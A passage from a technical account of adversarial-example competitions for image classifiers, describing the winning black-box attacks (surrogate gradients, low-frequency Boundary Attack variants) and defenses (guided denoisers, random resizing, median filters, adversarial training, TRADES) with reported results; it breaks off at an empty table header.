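Five of the surrogates were ordinary networks, four had gone through adversarial training with DDN, and two through ensemble adversarial training. Rony and Hafemann found that the adversarially trained ones gave better directions for the attack. In their example, the target was an adversarially trained DenseNet-161, and following the gradient of an adversarially trained ResNet-101 reached the target's decision boundary in a much shorter distance than following the gradient of a normally trained surrogate. Most of the leading defenses used some form of adversarial training, so the adversarially trained surrogates probably also resembled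 their targets more closely.

In the targeted track, the same method often found no image with the required label. In those cases, the program returned a training picture of the target class. It still came third, perhaps because the median score doesn't depend on how bad the worst results are.

Petuum-CMU relied on surrogates even more. The team trained them with the method behind its winning defense, described in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). It found that attacks transferred best from surrogates that balanced accuracy on ordinary images against accuracy on adversarial ones. The team ran PGD, FGSM and DeepFool, an attack that treats the network as linear at each step and moves toward the nearest decision boundary. The program submitted the image closest to the original among those that fooled the target. The untargeted entry used a single ResNet-34,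 and the targeted entry averaged the logits of a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-152.

This attack won the targeted track even though targeted attacks had hardly transferred in 2017. The AVC set no fixed limit on the size of the changes, so an attack could make larger ones when small ones failed. Petuum-CMU's surrogates had also been trained to be robust, like the models they stood in for.

### Searching 300 values instead of 12,288

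Cheng and Dong used a surrogate, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that the organisers had supplied, only to find a starting image. Their program then moved along the boundary as the Boundary Attack does, but drew its noise from a much smaller set of patterns. It drew 300 random values to fill a picture of 10 by 10 pixels, enlarged this smoothly to 40 by 40, and placed it in the middle of the 64 by 64 image, leaving the border free of noise. The team assumed that changing the main object would help most and that smooth noise would give better directions.

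Changes of this kind have 300 dimensions, so 1,000 patterns are more than enough to build any of them. The noise cannot add fine detail, or anything near the edges, but the close second place suggests that this limitation mattered little on the contest's photographs.

The program also learned from its successes. For each of the 300 values it kept a variance c_i, which determines how strongly the noise varies there, and updated it after every accepted step:

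$$p \leftarrow (1-c_c)\,p + \sqrt{c_c(2-c_c)}\;\frac{z}{\sigma}, \qquad c_i \leftarrow (1-c_{cov})\,c_i + c_{cov}\,p_i^2$$

Here z is the noise pattern that has just succeeded, σ is the size of the sideways step, and p is a running record of successful patterns. If successful patterns keep pushing a value in the same direction, its entry in p grows, and the program then varies that value more strongly. The constants c_c and c_cov, set to 0.01 and 0.001, control how fast the influence of older successes fades. The record resembles the running total of gradients in TSAIL's momentum method, which Dong had helped to develop, but it accumulates successful random patterns instead of gradients.

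The program also adapted the size of the step towards the photograph. It periodically multiplied the size by e^(r − 0.2), where r was the recent success rate, so the step grew by 22% at a success rate of 40% and shrank by 18% when nothing succeeded.

### The Biased Boundary Attack, step by step

Brunner and Diehl combined low-frequency noise and surrogate gradients in every step of the Boundary Attack. *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) describes the method and reports tests against the AVC's five best models.

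The attack starts from a picture of the target class. In their ImageNet experiments, the team chose the target-class picture closest to the photograph and moved it in a straight line towards the photograph until it reached the decision boundary. A binary search for this point usually took fewer than 10 queries.

Next, the attack draws a noise pattern for the sideways step. The original Boundary Attack draws every pixel value independently. Brunner and Diehl instead used Perlin noise, a computer graphics technique that produces smooth, cloud-like textures. They reasoned that the 2017 winners' denoisers and random transformations mostly removed fine-grained changes, so coarser ones should be more likely to work. Most of the AVC's winning defenses had no denoiser, but the smooth noise still helped. This fits what Sharma, Ding and Brubaker later found, that low-frequency changes also work well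 against adversarially trained networks.

The attack then computes a gradient on its surrogate, after moving the image slightly towards the photograph so that the surrogate sees it from the correct side of the boundary. It removes the part of the gradient that points along the line to the photograph, which leaves a sideways direction η_PG, and mixes this with the noise:

$$\eta_{biased} = (1-w)\,\eta + w\,\eta_{PG}$$

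Both directions have length 1, and the AVC entry set w to 0.5, so each sideways step pointed about 45 degrees away from both the random pattern and the surrogate's gradient. If the surrogate's gradient is a poor match for the target's, the random part can still lead to success, so the attack slows down instead of failing.

Finally, the attack takes the sideways step, moves towards the photograph and queries the target. In the ImageNet experiments, the sideways step was 5% of the current distance to the photograph and the step towards it was 0.2%. Halving the distance therefore takes about 346 accepted steps, so progress depends mainly on how many candidates the model mislabels as the attack requires. The program reduces both steps after a failure and restores their original size after a success or 50 failures in a row.

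To measure what each addition contributed in the AVC, Brunner and colleagues ran three versions of the targeted attack separately, each with all 1,000 queries:

| Version | Median L2 distance after 1,000 queries |
|---|---|
| Original Boundary Attack | 20.2 |
| With low-frequency noise | 15.1 |
| With low-frequency noise and surrogate gradients | 9.5 |

With the original version, the starting picture was still clearly visible at the end. The smooth noise reduced the distance by 25%, and the surrogate gradients reduced it by another 37%. The surrogate combined two baseline networks from the organisers, one of which was adversarially trained, whereas most other winning attacks used large ensembles that their teams had carefully trained.

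The ImageNet experiments show how the attack progresses as it uses more queries. The team attacked an ordinary Inception v3 on 1,000 images of 299 by 299 pixels. They counted a targeted attack as successful if the altered image was at an L2 distance of less than 25.89 from the original, the distance produced by changing every color value by 5% of its range.

| Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
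|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Boundary Attack | 1% | 3% | 17% | 33% |
| With low-frequency noise | 3% | 8% | 31% | 57% |
| With low-frequency noise and surrogate gradients | 5% | 8% | 32% | 60% |
| With both and a mask | 4% | 10% | 48% | 85% |
| PGD transfer attack | 7% | 8% | 9% | 9% |

The mask concentrates the noise where the current image and the photograph differ most. The team did not have time to include it in the AVC entry. Surrogate gradients helped much less on ImageNet than in the AVC, probably because the ImageNet surrogate had not gone through adversarial training. The transfer attack used the same surrogate and succeeded either almost immediately or not at all.

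### How much smaller the changes became

The organisers supplied five baselines for the untargeted track: two that add random noise, a shortened Boundary Attack, and two transfer attacks based on the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Brendel and colleagues ran the baselines and the five winning attacks against the same defenses. They report that the winners came much closer than the baselines to the results of white-box attacks.

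In Brunner and colleagues' tests, their entry in the targeted track reduced the Boundary Attack's median distance by 53%. For the untargeted track, they wrote a simple program that guesses random noise patterns and reduces their size whenever one succeeds. It reached a median distance of 11.15 with ordinary noise and 4.28 with Perlin noise. They submitted the Perlin version only as a test, but it was good enough for a place in the top ten. The leading score of 1.600 is 86% below the result for ordinary noise. The two scores may have been measured against different models, since the top five changed during the contest, but that probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

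Targeted changes remained much larger. Even the smallest ones that the five winning targeted attacks found against the three winning defenses contained recognisable parts of the target class, such as dog faces or pieces of pizza. Some of these parts may be left over from the attacks' starting pictures, but they may also mean that these defenses could be fooled only by something that really looked like the target.

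### How far the attacks adapted to their targets

Queries let an attack adapt to parts of a defense that the attacker doesn't know about. In 2017, Berdibekov's smoothing filter worked well because the attack had computed its changes without accounting for the filter. An attack with queries would have received the labels the model gave after filtering, so it could have rejected any change that the filter made harmless. Because the AVC allowed queries, it tested defenses much more severely in this respect than the 2017 contest did.

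A label shows whether a change works but not why it fails. An attacker who knows about a filter can include it when computing gradients, and one who knows how a defense combines several networks can attack them all together. The AVC's winners ran the same program against every model. Rony and Hafemann's program adapted to each target by refining the best of 22 prepared directions, and Petuum-CMU's chose among the results of three attacks. Cheng and Dong's program adjusted its search to the labels each model returned, but used the same assumptions about useful noise for all of them.

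Two of the teams knew one defense very well because it was their own. Petuum-CMU came first in the defense track and JeromeR third, so both defenses were among the five models used to score the attacks. A ResNet-152 had half the weight in Petuum-CMU's defense, and the team's targeted attack used a surrogate with the same architecture and training method. This may have helped Petuum-CMU win the targeted attack track, but its own defense was only one of the five scoring models.

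Attackers could not see the models' gradients, but an attacker can estimate gradients from labels. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2020) does this by making small random changes to an image at the decision boundary and using the labels to tell which side each changed image falls on. Each estimate takes many queries, so the limit of 1,000 protected the models, as did keeping their weights secret. In the ImageNet experiments, the combination of methods that Brunner and Diehl used in the AVC succeeded on 8% of images after 1,000 queries and on 60% after 15,000.

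## Winning defenses that alter the image before classifying it

The top four defenses of the NIPS 2017 contest all changed the image before a classifier labelled it. Few teams had the computing power for adversarial training on ImageNet. Teams could download adversarially trained networks, but Sharma and colleagues point out that attackers could download the same ones. Adding a step to alter the image before it reached a public network took little computing power, and attackers would not know what the step was.

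These defenses add a step that alters each image before it is classified. An attacker who does not know about this step designs an image to fool the classifier alone. The defense succeeds if the added step disrupts the attacker's changes but preserves enough of the photograph for it to be classified correctly. Filters looked promising because adversarial changes resemble fine-grained noise, which many image-processing methods can remove. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that human eyesight may partly explain this resemblance, since blurring the changes often reveals a considerable component that varies gradually across the image.

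### TSAIL's guided denoiser

In TSAIL's winning defense, T was a neural network, called a denoiser, that estimated the attacker's change and subtracted it from the image:

$$\hat{d} = D(x^{adv}), \qquad \hat{x} = x^{adv} - \hat{d}$$

D is the denoiser, d̂ is its estimate of the change and x̂ is the cleaned image. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) report that they first tried an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a small summary and redraws the image from it. The redrawn images lost so much detail that an ordinary Inception v3's accuracy on unattacked photographs fell from 76.7% to 58.3%.

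The team then switched to a U-net, named for the shape of its diagram. One arm of the U halves the resolution four times, shrinking a picture 299 pixels wide to a grid about 19 wide. The other arm enlarges the grid again, and at each size it also receives the first arm's results for that size, which carry the fine detail that the small grid cannot hold. The U-net's task is also easier, because it predicts only the attacker's change instead of the whole picture. With this design, accuracy on unaltered photographs was 75.3%.

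Training the U-net to match the original pixels still did not protect the classifier. On adversarial examples made on Inception v3 with a budget of 16, it reduced the difference in pixel values by 62%, but accuracy went from 14.4% to 13.8%. Liao and colleagues looked for the reason by measuring the relative difference between the cleaned image and the original at each layer l of the classifier:

$$E_l = \frac{\lVert f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\rVert_1}{\lVert f_l(x)\rVert_1}$$

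Here f_l(x) is the output of layer l for image x. The difference was small in the early layers but grew with each layer. By the last layer, it was close to the difference for an uncleaned adversarial image and much larger than the difference for an image with random noise. The denoiser had removed most of the change to the image, but apparently not the part that caused the misclassification.

The team therefore trained the denoiser to reduce the difference inside the classifier instead:

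$$L = \lVert f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\rVert_1$$

This training changes only the denoiser's weights, not the classifier's. The loss compares the classifier's response to the cleaned image with its response to the original, so no correct labels are needed. One version compared the outputs of the last convolutional layer, which holds the features from which the classifier computes its scores, and another compared the logits. A third version instead used the ordinary classification loss, which does require labels.

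The next table gives the share of images each defense labelled correctly. The adversarial examples have a budget of 16 and come from FGSM and a four-step version of the basic iterative method.

| Defense | Unaltered | Examples made on Inception v3 | Examples made on Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Inception v3) | 76.7% | 14.4% | 41.0% |
| Denoiser trained on pixels | 75.3% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
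| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Denoiser trained on features | 76.1% | 67.4% | 71.8% |
| Denoiser trained on logits | 76.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% |
| Denoiser trained on labels | 74.9% | 73.2% | 71.1% |

The three guided denoisers did better than ensemble adversarial training and needed much less data. The team trained them for at most 30 passes over 210,000 adversarial images, made from 30,000 photographs. The adversarially trained network took about 200 passes over 1.2 million images.

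No attacker in these tests knew about the denoiser. Liao and colleagues call the attacks on Inception v3 white-box because they used the classifier behind the denoiser, but concede in a footnote that "oblivious attacks" would be the proper term. The tests on Inception v4 involved a network that was not used in training, but the attacks again came from FGSM and the basic iterative method, which had also produced the training images.

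Within those limits the denoiser generalised well. A denoiser trained with Inception v3 gave a ResNet 72.7% accuracy on the Inception v4 examples, compared with 74.6% for one trained with that ResNet. Another, trained on only 750 of ImageNet's categories, raised accuracy on the other 250 from 41.7% to 72.2%, so it had evidently learned more about the attackers' changes than about the objects in the pictures.

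The cleaned images also differed more from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the adversarial images did. Liao and colleagues concluded that the denoiser removed some of the attacker's change and added a change of its own that pushed the classifier back towards the right answer.

For the contest, TSAIL used the version trained on features. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the team took 20,000 photographs from ImageNet's training set, 20 from each category, and altered them with 14 attacks. All the attacks had a budget of 16, and most were iterative attacks on many networks at once. The entry contained four classifiers, each with its own denoiser. Two had gone through ensemble adversarial training (an Inception v3 and the released Inception ResNet v2), and two were ordinary networks (ResNet-152 and ResNeXt-101). The program averaged their logits and returned the category with the highest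 average.

Because the denoiser was trained on particular attacks, an unfamiliar one could defeat it. When Xie and colleagues, the winners of the CAAD 2018 defense track, rescored TSAIL's defense against the five best attacks of 2017, the two most damaging were iwiwi's attack network and toshi-k's attack with smoothed gradients. Without those two, the all-or-nothing score rose from 0.04% to 13.4%. The perturbation budget was 32, twice the maximum in the denoiser's training data, so the defense would probably have done poorly anyway. But iwiwi's and toshi-k's attacks also produced patterns unlike those of FGSM and its iterative versions. Liao and colleagues had suggested adding examples from attack networks to the training data in future. Because the contest used an average score, the team had little reason to worry about such gaps.

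### Random resizing and padding

The runner-up, iyswim, used a much simpler step that needed no training. The program enlarged each image from 299 pixels square to a random size between 310 and 330, then placed it at a random position on a black square of 331 pixels. An image 310 pixels wide fits in 22 × 22 = 484 positions, while one 330 pixels wide fits in only four. Over all sizes r, the number of possible results is

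$$\sum_{r=310}^{330} (332-r)^2 = 3{,}794$$

The program also mirrored the image half the time, which doubled the number of possible versions. It made 30 versions of each image, passed them all to the network that Tramèr and colleagues had released, and averaged the predictions.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, explain why they combined randomization with an adversarially trained network. They expected a small shift in the image to defeat iterative attacks, because those attacks fit their changes closely to one network. Single-step attacks are cruder and survive a shift more easily, but adversarial training already gave some protection against them.

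They tested the idea on ImageNet photographs that their networks had classified correctly, using sizes from 299 to 330 pixels. Their attacks included DeepFool and one by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner that uses optimisation to search for a small change that alters the label. The table shows accuracy with and without the random step. In the last row, the attacker knew about the step and tried to fool the network on 21 combinations of size and position at once.

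| Attack | Inception v3 | With random step | Released network | With random step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 10 | 33.0% | 52.4% | 90.2% | 94.3% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 0.2% | 99.1% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0% | 96.9% | 0.9% | 98.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner, 21 patterns | 0.6% | 62.9% | 5.8% | 86.1% |

On unaltered images, the random step lowered the released network's accuracy by only 0.8 points. Shifting an image by a single pixel often made the iterative attacks fail. When the team enlarged images from 330 to 331 pixels after an attacker had prepared them for the smaller size, Inception v3's accuracy under the Carlini and Wagner attack rose from 2.6% to 97.8%. Random changes of brightness, colour or contrast were much less effective. With random brightness, accuracy under the same attack was only 34.5%.

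However, DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack are easy cases for this defense. Both search for a small change, so they tend to leave the image just across the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance can move it back. Contest attackers normally used the whole perturbation budget, and many attacked several networks at once. FGSM, which also uses its full budget, fooled the protected Inception v3 on nearly half of the images.

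The contest results fit this reading. Random resizing and padding, which take only a few lines of code, raised the released network's average score from 77.3% to 92.4% and its worst-case score from 1.9% to 25.2%. At least one attack still fooled the defense on about three-quarters of the photographs, whereas the protected network had never scored below 86% in the authors' own tests.

The test with 21 patterns also showed that an attacker could make progress by preparing for many versions of the image. The team argued that preparing for all 12,528 versions in its experiments was computationally impossible, but an attacker does not need to do so if a change that works on a varied sample usually works on the rest. Averaging 30 predictions makes the defense's answer steadier, which improves accuracy but gives the attacker a more predictable target. Sharma and colleagues note that researchers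 with full knowledge of the two leading defenses later broke both.

### A median filter for adversarially trained networks

Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who competed as erko, came fourth with a median filter, which replaces each pixel's value with the median of a two-by-two window. This removes isolated changes but lets smooth ones through. If the four values are 100, 102, 103 and 130, the median is 102.5, and the stray 130 hardly affects it. If an attacker raises all four by 16, the median also rises by 16.

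Berdibekov passed the filtered image to several adversarially trained networks and averaged their predictions. Using only adversarially trained networks was essential. The table gives error rates from his tests with a modified Carlini and Wagner attack at a budget of 16.

| Classifier | Attack made on | Errors without filter | Errors with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (ordinary) | Seven ordinary networks, including this one | 100% | 97.5% |
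| Inception v4 (ordinary) | The same seven | 80.6% | 75.6% |
| Four adversarially trained networks | The same seven | 28.8% | 35.0% |
| Four adversarially trained networks | Those four | 100% | 39.4% |
| Four adversarially trained networks | Nine networks of both kinds, including those four | 99.4% | 43.1% |

The filter barely helped the ordinary networks. It cut the errors of the adversarially trained ones from 100% to 39.4%, a drop far too large to be chance, but only when the attack had used those same networks. When the attack had used ordinary networks, errors rose from 28.8% to 35.0%, so the filter seems to have done slight harm. All the percentages are multiples of 1/160, so he probably used 160 images, and that rise amounts to ten of them.

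Berdibekov speculated that the filter was not cleaning the images. If it had been, it should have helped every classifier. One possible explanation is that adversarial training removes the weaknesses that broad patterns can exploit but leaves those that depend on an exact arrangement of neighbouring pixels. The filter would disturb that arrangement but do little about the broad patterns that fool ordinary networks. His tests do not settle this, but the explanation is consistent with later work by Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, who found that low-frequency changes worked particularly well against adversarially trained networks with filters in front of them.

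The filter also worked better at small budgets. At a budget of 2, it cut the success rate of his strongest attack against the adversarially trained networks from 91.9% to 10.6%. This probably helped his average score, which covered both small and large budgets.

### What is known about Anil Thomas and Rafael Moraes

Anil Thomas, who placed third, combined several transformations. According to *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, they included JPEG compression, rotation, shifting and zooming. JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, and the other three move the picture's content relative to the pixel grid, much as iyswim's random step did. His worst-case score of 26.7% was close to iyswim's.

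Moraes's defense, which had the best worst-case score, applied a random perturbation to each image before running the released network. Little else is known about it. Kurakin and colleagues report a median time of 17 seconds per batch, the same as for the released network alone, while iyswim's defense took 126 seconds. Moraes therefore probably ran the network once per image, without averaging over many versions. His lower average score suggests that his perturbation was stronger than iyswim's and caused more errors on easy images, though classifying a single random version would also produce more mistakes than averaging over 30.

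Tramèr and colleagues remark that defenses with ensemble adversarial training did better against their most damaging attack than TSAIL's, which scored 11.8%. The evidence for this is mixed, because two of TSAIL's four classifiers had also gone through such training, and the released network on its own did even worse than TSAIL's defense in the worst case. The better defenses all had a hidden step in front of the network that did not depend on examples of particular attacks.

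### Two bits per pixel value

In the third-placed defense of CAAD 2018, Sharma and colleagues kept only the two most significant bits of each pixel value, then gave the filtered image to all five publicly released adversarially trained networks. They expected such networks to cope with coarse images because adversarial training seemed to make them rely on more robust features.

The team compared this filter with its random-replacement defense on the development images, at a budget of 32, and then tried to improve it. The table gives the accuracies.

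| | Random replacement | Two bits | Two bits and noise | Two bits, noise and jigsaw rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 77.8% | 89.3% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| FGSM | 53.8% | 73.3% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Momentum, 7 steps | 39.2% | 39.6% | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| Attack network, doubled | 33.3% | 2.0% | 23.8% | 42.0% |

The two-bit filter did better on unaltered images and under weak attacks, but it failed almost completely against the attack network that the team was about to submit. Mild random noise raised accuracy against the two stronger attacks but lowered it on everything else. Skipping the label "jigsaw puzzle" raised accuracy against the team's own attack by another 18 points.

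Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they achieved this last gain only because they knew exactly which attack they were defending against. The rule does not help against an attack that pushes images into other categories. It also gives a wrong answer whenever the networks correctly recognise a real jigsaw puzzle, although this did not affect accuracy on the development images.

The filter looked much stronger against targeted attacks. None of the team's 10-step versions produced the chosen label on more than 0.15% of images, though the defense would still have lost a point for any other wrong label.

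This defense placed third in the contest but scored below 10%, as did every other entry outside the top two, so its rank is little evidence of its strength. If the three attacks in the table had succeeded independently of one another, all three would have failed on only about 12% of photographs, and the contest had 48 attackers.

### Why hidden steps suited these contests

The attacker studies the classifier f, but the defender runs f(T(x')), which applies the transformation T to the attacked image x' before classifying it. This mismatch weakens the attack most when the attacker's change to the image is finely tuned to f. An attacker who knows T can largely remove the mismatch by accounting for T in the attack, approximating its gradient if T has no useful one.

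*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) tested defenses such as cropping, JPEG compression and reducing the number of bits per pixel. It compared them with ensemble adversarial training under the explicit assumption that the attacker does not know the transformation. The transformations did best against iterative attacks, and against DeepFool they were 18 to 24 times as robust as ensemble adversarial training. The 2017 contest rules applied the same assumption about attackers to every entrant.

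Averaging scores across attacks, many of them weak, also favored defenses that altered the image only slightly. The two-bit filter would have been a poor choice under that rule because it mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered photographs.

An attacker can prepare for the common kinds of image alteration without knowing which one a defender uses. The random-resizing attack from *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* succeeded on an average of 73.0% of images against reproductions of the top 2017 defenses and the official baselines, compared with 66.4% for TSAIL's winning attack. The top three defenses of 2017 then became standard targets for new transfer attacks, and *Admix* (2021) still included them among the nine defenses it tested.

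## Winning defenses that retrain the classifier

The leading defenses of 2017 cleaned, shifted or blurred an image before passing it to a classifier. The teams behind the winner of CAAD 2018 and the top three defenses in the AVC instead retrained the classifier itself on adversarial examples, most of which came from multi-step attacks. Cihang Xie's random resizing defense came second in 2017. A year later, he and colleagues at Facebook AI Research and Johns Hopkins University won the CAAD defense track with an adversarially trained network.

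### Training against a 30-step attack

Sharma and colleagues call adversarial training the only defense that had held up over time, but they say it offers no guarantees and that the network can overfit to the adversarial examples it trains on, which leaves it vulnerable to unfamiliar ones. They also considered the computation it requires impractical on ImageNet, though Xie and colleagues had 128 graphics processors for the task.

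Each training step began with 4,096 photographs. For each one, the program picked a wrong label at random and ran PGD towards that label for 30 steps of size 1, with a budget of 16. In 80% of the batches the attack started from a random point within the budget, and in the rest it started from the unaltered photograph. The budget let each pixel value change by up to 16 in either direction, so 30 steps could carry it almost from one end of that range to the other. The program then updated the network's weights once, using only the altered images.

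Training ran for 110 passes over ImageNet's 1.28 million images, which took about 38 hours for a ResNet-101 and 52 hours for the deeper ResNet-152. On a single processor of the same kind, the ResNet-152 would have taken about nine months.

Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images. A ResNet-152 trained on clean images correctly labelled 78.9% of unaltered validation photographs, compared with 62.3% for the adversarially trained one. That loss would have hurt a defense badly under the average scoring of 2017, but it was worth accepting under the all-or-nothing scoring of CAAD 2018.

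### Denoising inside the network

TSAIL's work on its 2017 denoiser had shown that a small change to an image can grow as it passes through a classifier's layers. Xie and colleagues looked at this growth in feature maps, grids that show how strongly a network responds to some pattern at each position in the image. In one example, a feature map for a photograph of a digital clock was active mainly in the meaningful parts of the image. For the adversarial version, which the network labelled "space heater", the same map was active across irrelevant areas too.

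The team treated these false responses as noise and added parts to the network that reduce it. They could see the noise in the feature maps but had no good way to compare its level between networks, because adding a part and retraining tends to change the size of all the features. The maps therefore illustrate the idea, but the evidence that the method works has to come from the accuracy figures.

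The new part is called a denoising block. It takes a feature map x and replaces the features at each position i with a weighted average over all positions j, an operation known as non-local means. It then passes the result through a 1×1 convolution, W, and adds it to the original features:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)} \sum_{j} f(x_i, x_j)\, x_j, \qquad z_i = x_i + W y_i$$

Here x_i is the list of feature values at position i, f determines how much weight position j gets, C(x) is a normalising factor, and z is the block's output. In the version that worked best, which the team calls Gaussian, the weights are

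$$f(x_i, x_j) = e^{\,\theta(x_i)^{T} \phi(x_j) / \sqrt{d}}, \qquad C(x) = \sum_j f(x_i, x_j)$$

where θ and φ are learned transformations of the features and d is the number of channels, or values per position. This is the same calculation as self-attention in language models. A simpler version uses the dot product of x_i and x_j as the weight and divides by the number of positions, so it needs no learned transformations.

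Suppose an attack has caused a false response of 6 on a patch of bare wall. Other patches of wall have similar features overall, so they receive most of the weight in the average. If 80% of the weight goes to patches where this response is 0 and 20% stays on the patch itself, the average is 1.2. A local filter would average only neighbouring positions, which the attack may have disturbed in the same way.

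Averaging can also remove real detail, and the other two parts of the block limit that damage. Adding x_i, known as a skip connection, carries the original features past the filter. The 1×1 convolution mixes the channels at each position using learned weights, so training determines how much of the filtered version to add, if any. Removing the convolution considerably reduced accuracy under white-box attack, and the network failed to train without the skip connection.

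The blocks were part of the network throughout adversarial training, unlike the image filters of 2017. The PGD attack computed its gradients through the blocks at every step, so the network had to become robust to attacks that took them into account.

### How much came from training and how much from the blocks

To separate the two causes, Xie and colleagues ran the five best attacks of 2017 against several versions of their network. They used ImageNet validation photographs, the all-or-nothing score and the 2018 perturbation budget of 32, although they had trained the networks with a budget of 16.

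| Network | Accuracy under all five attacks |
|---|---|
| ResNet-152 with adversarial training | 43.1% |
| With four "null" blocks (no filter) | 44.1% |
| With four blocks using local filters | 43.6% to 44.4% |
| With four non-local blocks, dot product | 46.2% |
| With four non-local blocks, Gaussian | 46.4% |
| With a Gaussian block after every residual block | 49.5% |

Adversarial training accounts for most of the result. In the same test, the 2017 winner, TSAIL's denoiser, scored 0.04%, while the adversarially trained network without Gaussian blocks scored 43.1%. Adding four Gaussian blocks raised that score by 3.3 points, and putting one after every residual block (the network's basic unit) raised it by another 3.1.

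The null blocks contain the convolution and the skip connection but no filter, so their gain of about one point shows how much of the improvement could come from a larger network alone. Blocks with local filters did no better, so averaging over the whole image seems to be what helped. The largest version had no such control, so some of the last 3.1 points may be due to its extra size.

Part of the blocks' benefit came from better recognition of unaltered images. With four Gaussian blocks, the adversarially trained network labelled 65.3% of these images correctly, three points more than without the blocks. Its accuracy under attack was about 71% of its accuracy on unaltered images, compared with about 69% without the blocks. The blocks made no significant difference in networks trained only on unaltered images, so the three-point gain was not a general improvement in image recognition. The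 blocks seem to have recovered some of the accuracy lost through adversarial training.

### The CAAD 2018 result

For the contest, the team used a ResNeXt-101, a variant of ResNet that splits each layer's work among parallel paths, with a denoising block after every residual block. The program ran the network once per image, without averaging over several networks or versions of the image. It labelled 50.6% of the secret photographs correctly under all 48 attacks.

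TSAIL came second with 40.8%. Xie and colleagues report this score but do not describe the method. The entry is very unlikely to have been a light revision of the team's 2017 defense, because that one did so badly under the new budget and scoring. GeekPwn lists TSAIL third in the live matches at the Shanghai final, and IYSWIM, the team of Xie and his colleague Yuxin Wu, first.

The contest score is close to the 49.5% from the team's own test, although the contest had nearly ten times as many attacks. Its photographs, however, were probably easier to recognise than ImageNet's validation images.

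The third-placed defense, from Sharma and colleagues, also relied on adversarial training and scored below 10%. Its five networks were public, and the one that Tramèr and colleagues released had been trained on much weaker attacks. The winning network had private weights and was trained against a 30-step attack. The contest result alone does not show which difference mattered more.

### The top three defenses in the AVC

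The top three defenses in the AVC, which Brendel and colleagues list with their teams' own accounts, all used adversarial training.

| Rank | Team | Networks | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Petuum-CMU | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 | TRADES |
| 2 | Wilson (Tsinghua University) | Two ResNet-18s and an Inception v4 | PGD examples combined with examples made on other networks |
| 3 | JeromeR (LIVIA, Montreal) | ResNeXt-50 | Nearest adversarial examples, found with DDN |

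Because the images were small, this kind of training took far less computation than on ImageNet. Wilson ran all its experiments on a single GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming graphics card.

All three entries were much more robust than the organisers' baselines against the contest's winning attacks. One of those baselines had also used adversarial logit pairing, a form of adversarial training, so the use of adversarial training alone does not explain the winners' lead.

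### How Petuum-CMU balanced accuracy and robustness

Petuum-CMU's method, TRADES, starts from the observation that a classifier can fail on an image in two ways. It may mislabel the original, or it may label the original correctly but change its answer after some permitted alteration. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* calls the rates of these failures the natural error and the boundary error. No image can belong to both groups, so together they make up the robust error, the share of images on which an ideal attacker succeeds:

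$$R_{rob}(f) = R_{nat}(f) + R_{bdy}(f)$$

Reducing one of the two parts can increase the other. The team gives an artificial example in which the data lie on a line and the correct class alternates every ε units. A classifier that follows this pattern exactly makes no natural errors, but every point is within ε of a boundary, so an attacker always succeeds. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, but no attacker can make it worse, so its robust error is 50%, compared with 100% for the first.

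Training can't minimize either error directly, because each is a count of mistakes. A small change to the weights usually leaves the count unchanged, so the gradient is zero. TRADES replaces both counts with smoother quantities, using the ordinary classification loss in place of the natural error.

For the boundary error, take the case of two classes, where the classifier f gives a positive score for one class and a negative score for the other. An image x lies within ε of the decision boundary when some permitted neighbour x' gets a different label, which means that f(x) and f(x') have opposite signs and their product is negative. Let φ be a decreasing loss function that is never negative and is at least 1 at zero. It is then at least 1 whenever the two labels differ, so it can only overstate the number of such images:

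$$R_{bdy}(f) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \phi\big(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

With the hinge loss φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0) and λ = 1, if an image scores 2 and its worst neighbour scores −0.5, the product of the two scores is −1 and the penalty is 2. If the worst neighbour scores 0.25, the label stays the same, but the penalty is still 0.5 because the boundary is close. If the worst neighbour scores 1.5, the penalty is zero.

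For many classes, the team replaces φ with a loss L, such as cross-entropy, that compares two sets of predictions. The classifier's weights θ then solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct predictions on unaltered images. The second penalises the largest gap between the prediction for an image and the prediction for any permitted alteration of it. A larger 1/λ puts more weight on robustness.

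Ordinary adversarial training uses only the loss on the altered image, measured against the correct label, so it has no separate setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Adversarial logit pairing is more like TRADES because it also penalises a gap between two predictions. But it finds the altered image by increasing the loss against the correct label, whereas TRADES looks for the image that makes the gap as large as possible.

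TRADES starts that search by adding a tiny amount of random noise to the original image, then follows the gradient with PGD. The noise is needed because the gap is at its minimum at the original image, so the gradient there is zero and an attack starting there would not move.

The proof is best read as a reason for choosing this objective, since it does not guarantee that the trained network entered in the contest is robust. The team proved its bound for two classes, and the bound applies a further transformation to the classification loss that the practical method omits, relying on λ to compensate. PGD also only approximates the worst neighbour.

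The team measured the effect of 1/λ on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and a 20-step attack with a budget of about 8. The boundary error in the last column is the measured robust error minus the natural error.

| 1/λ | Natural error | Robust error | Boundary error |
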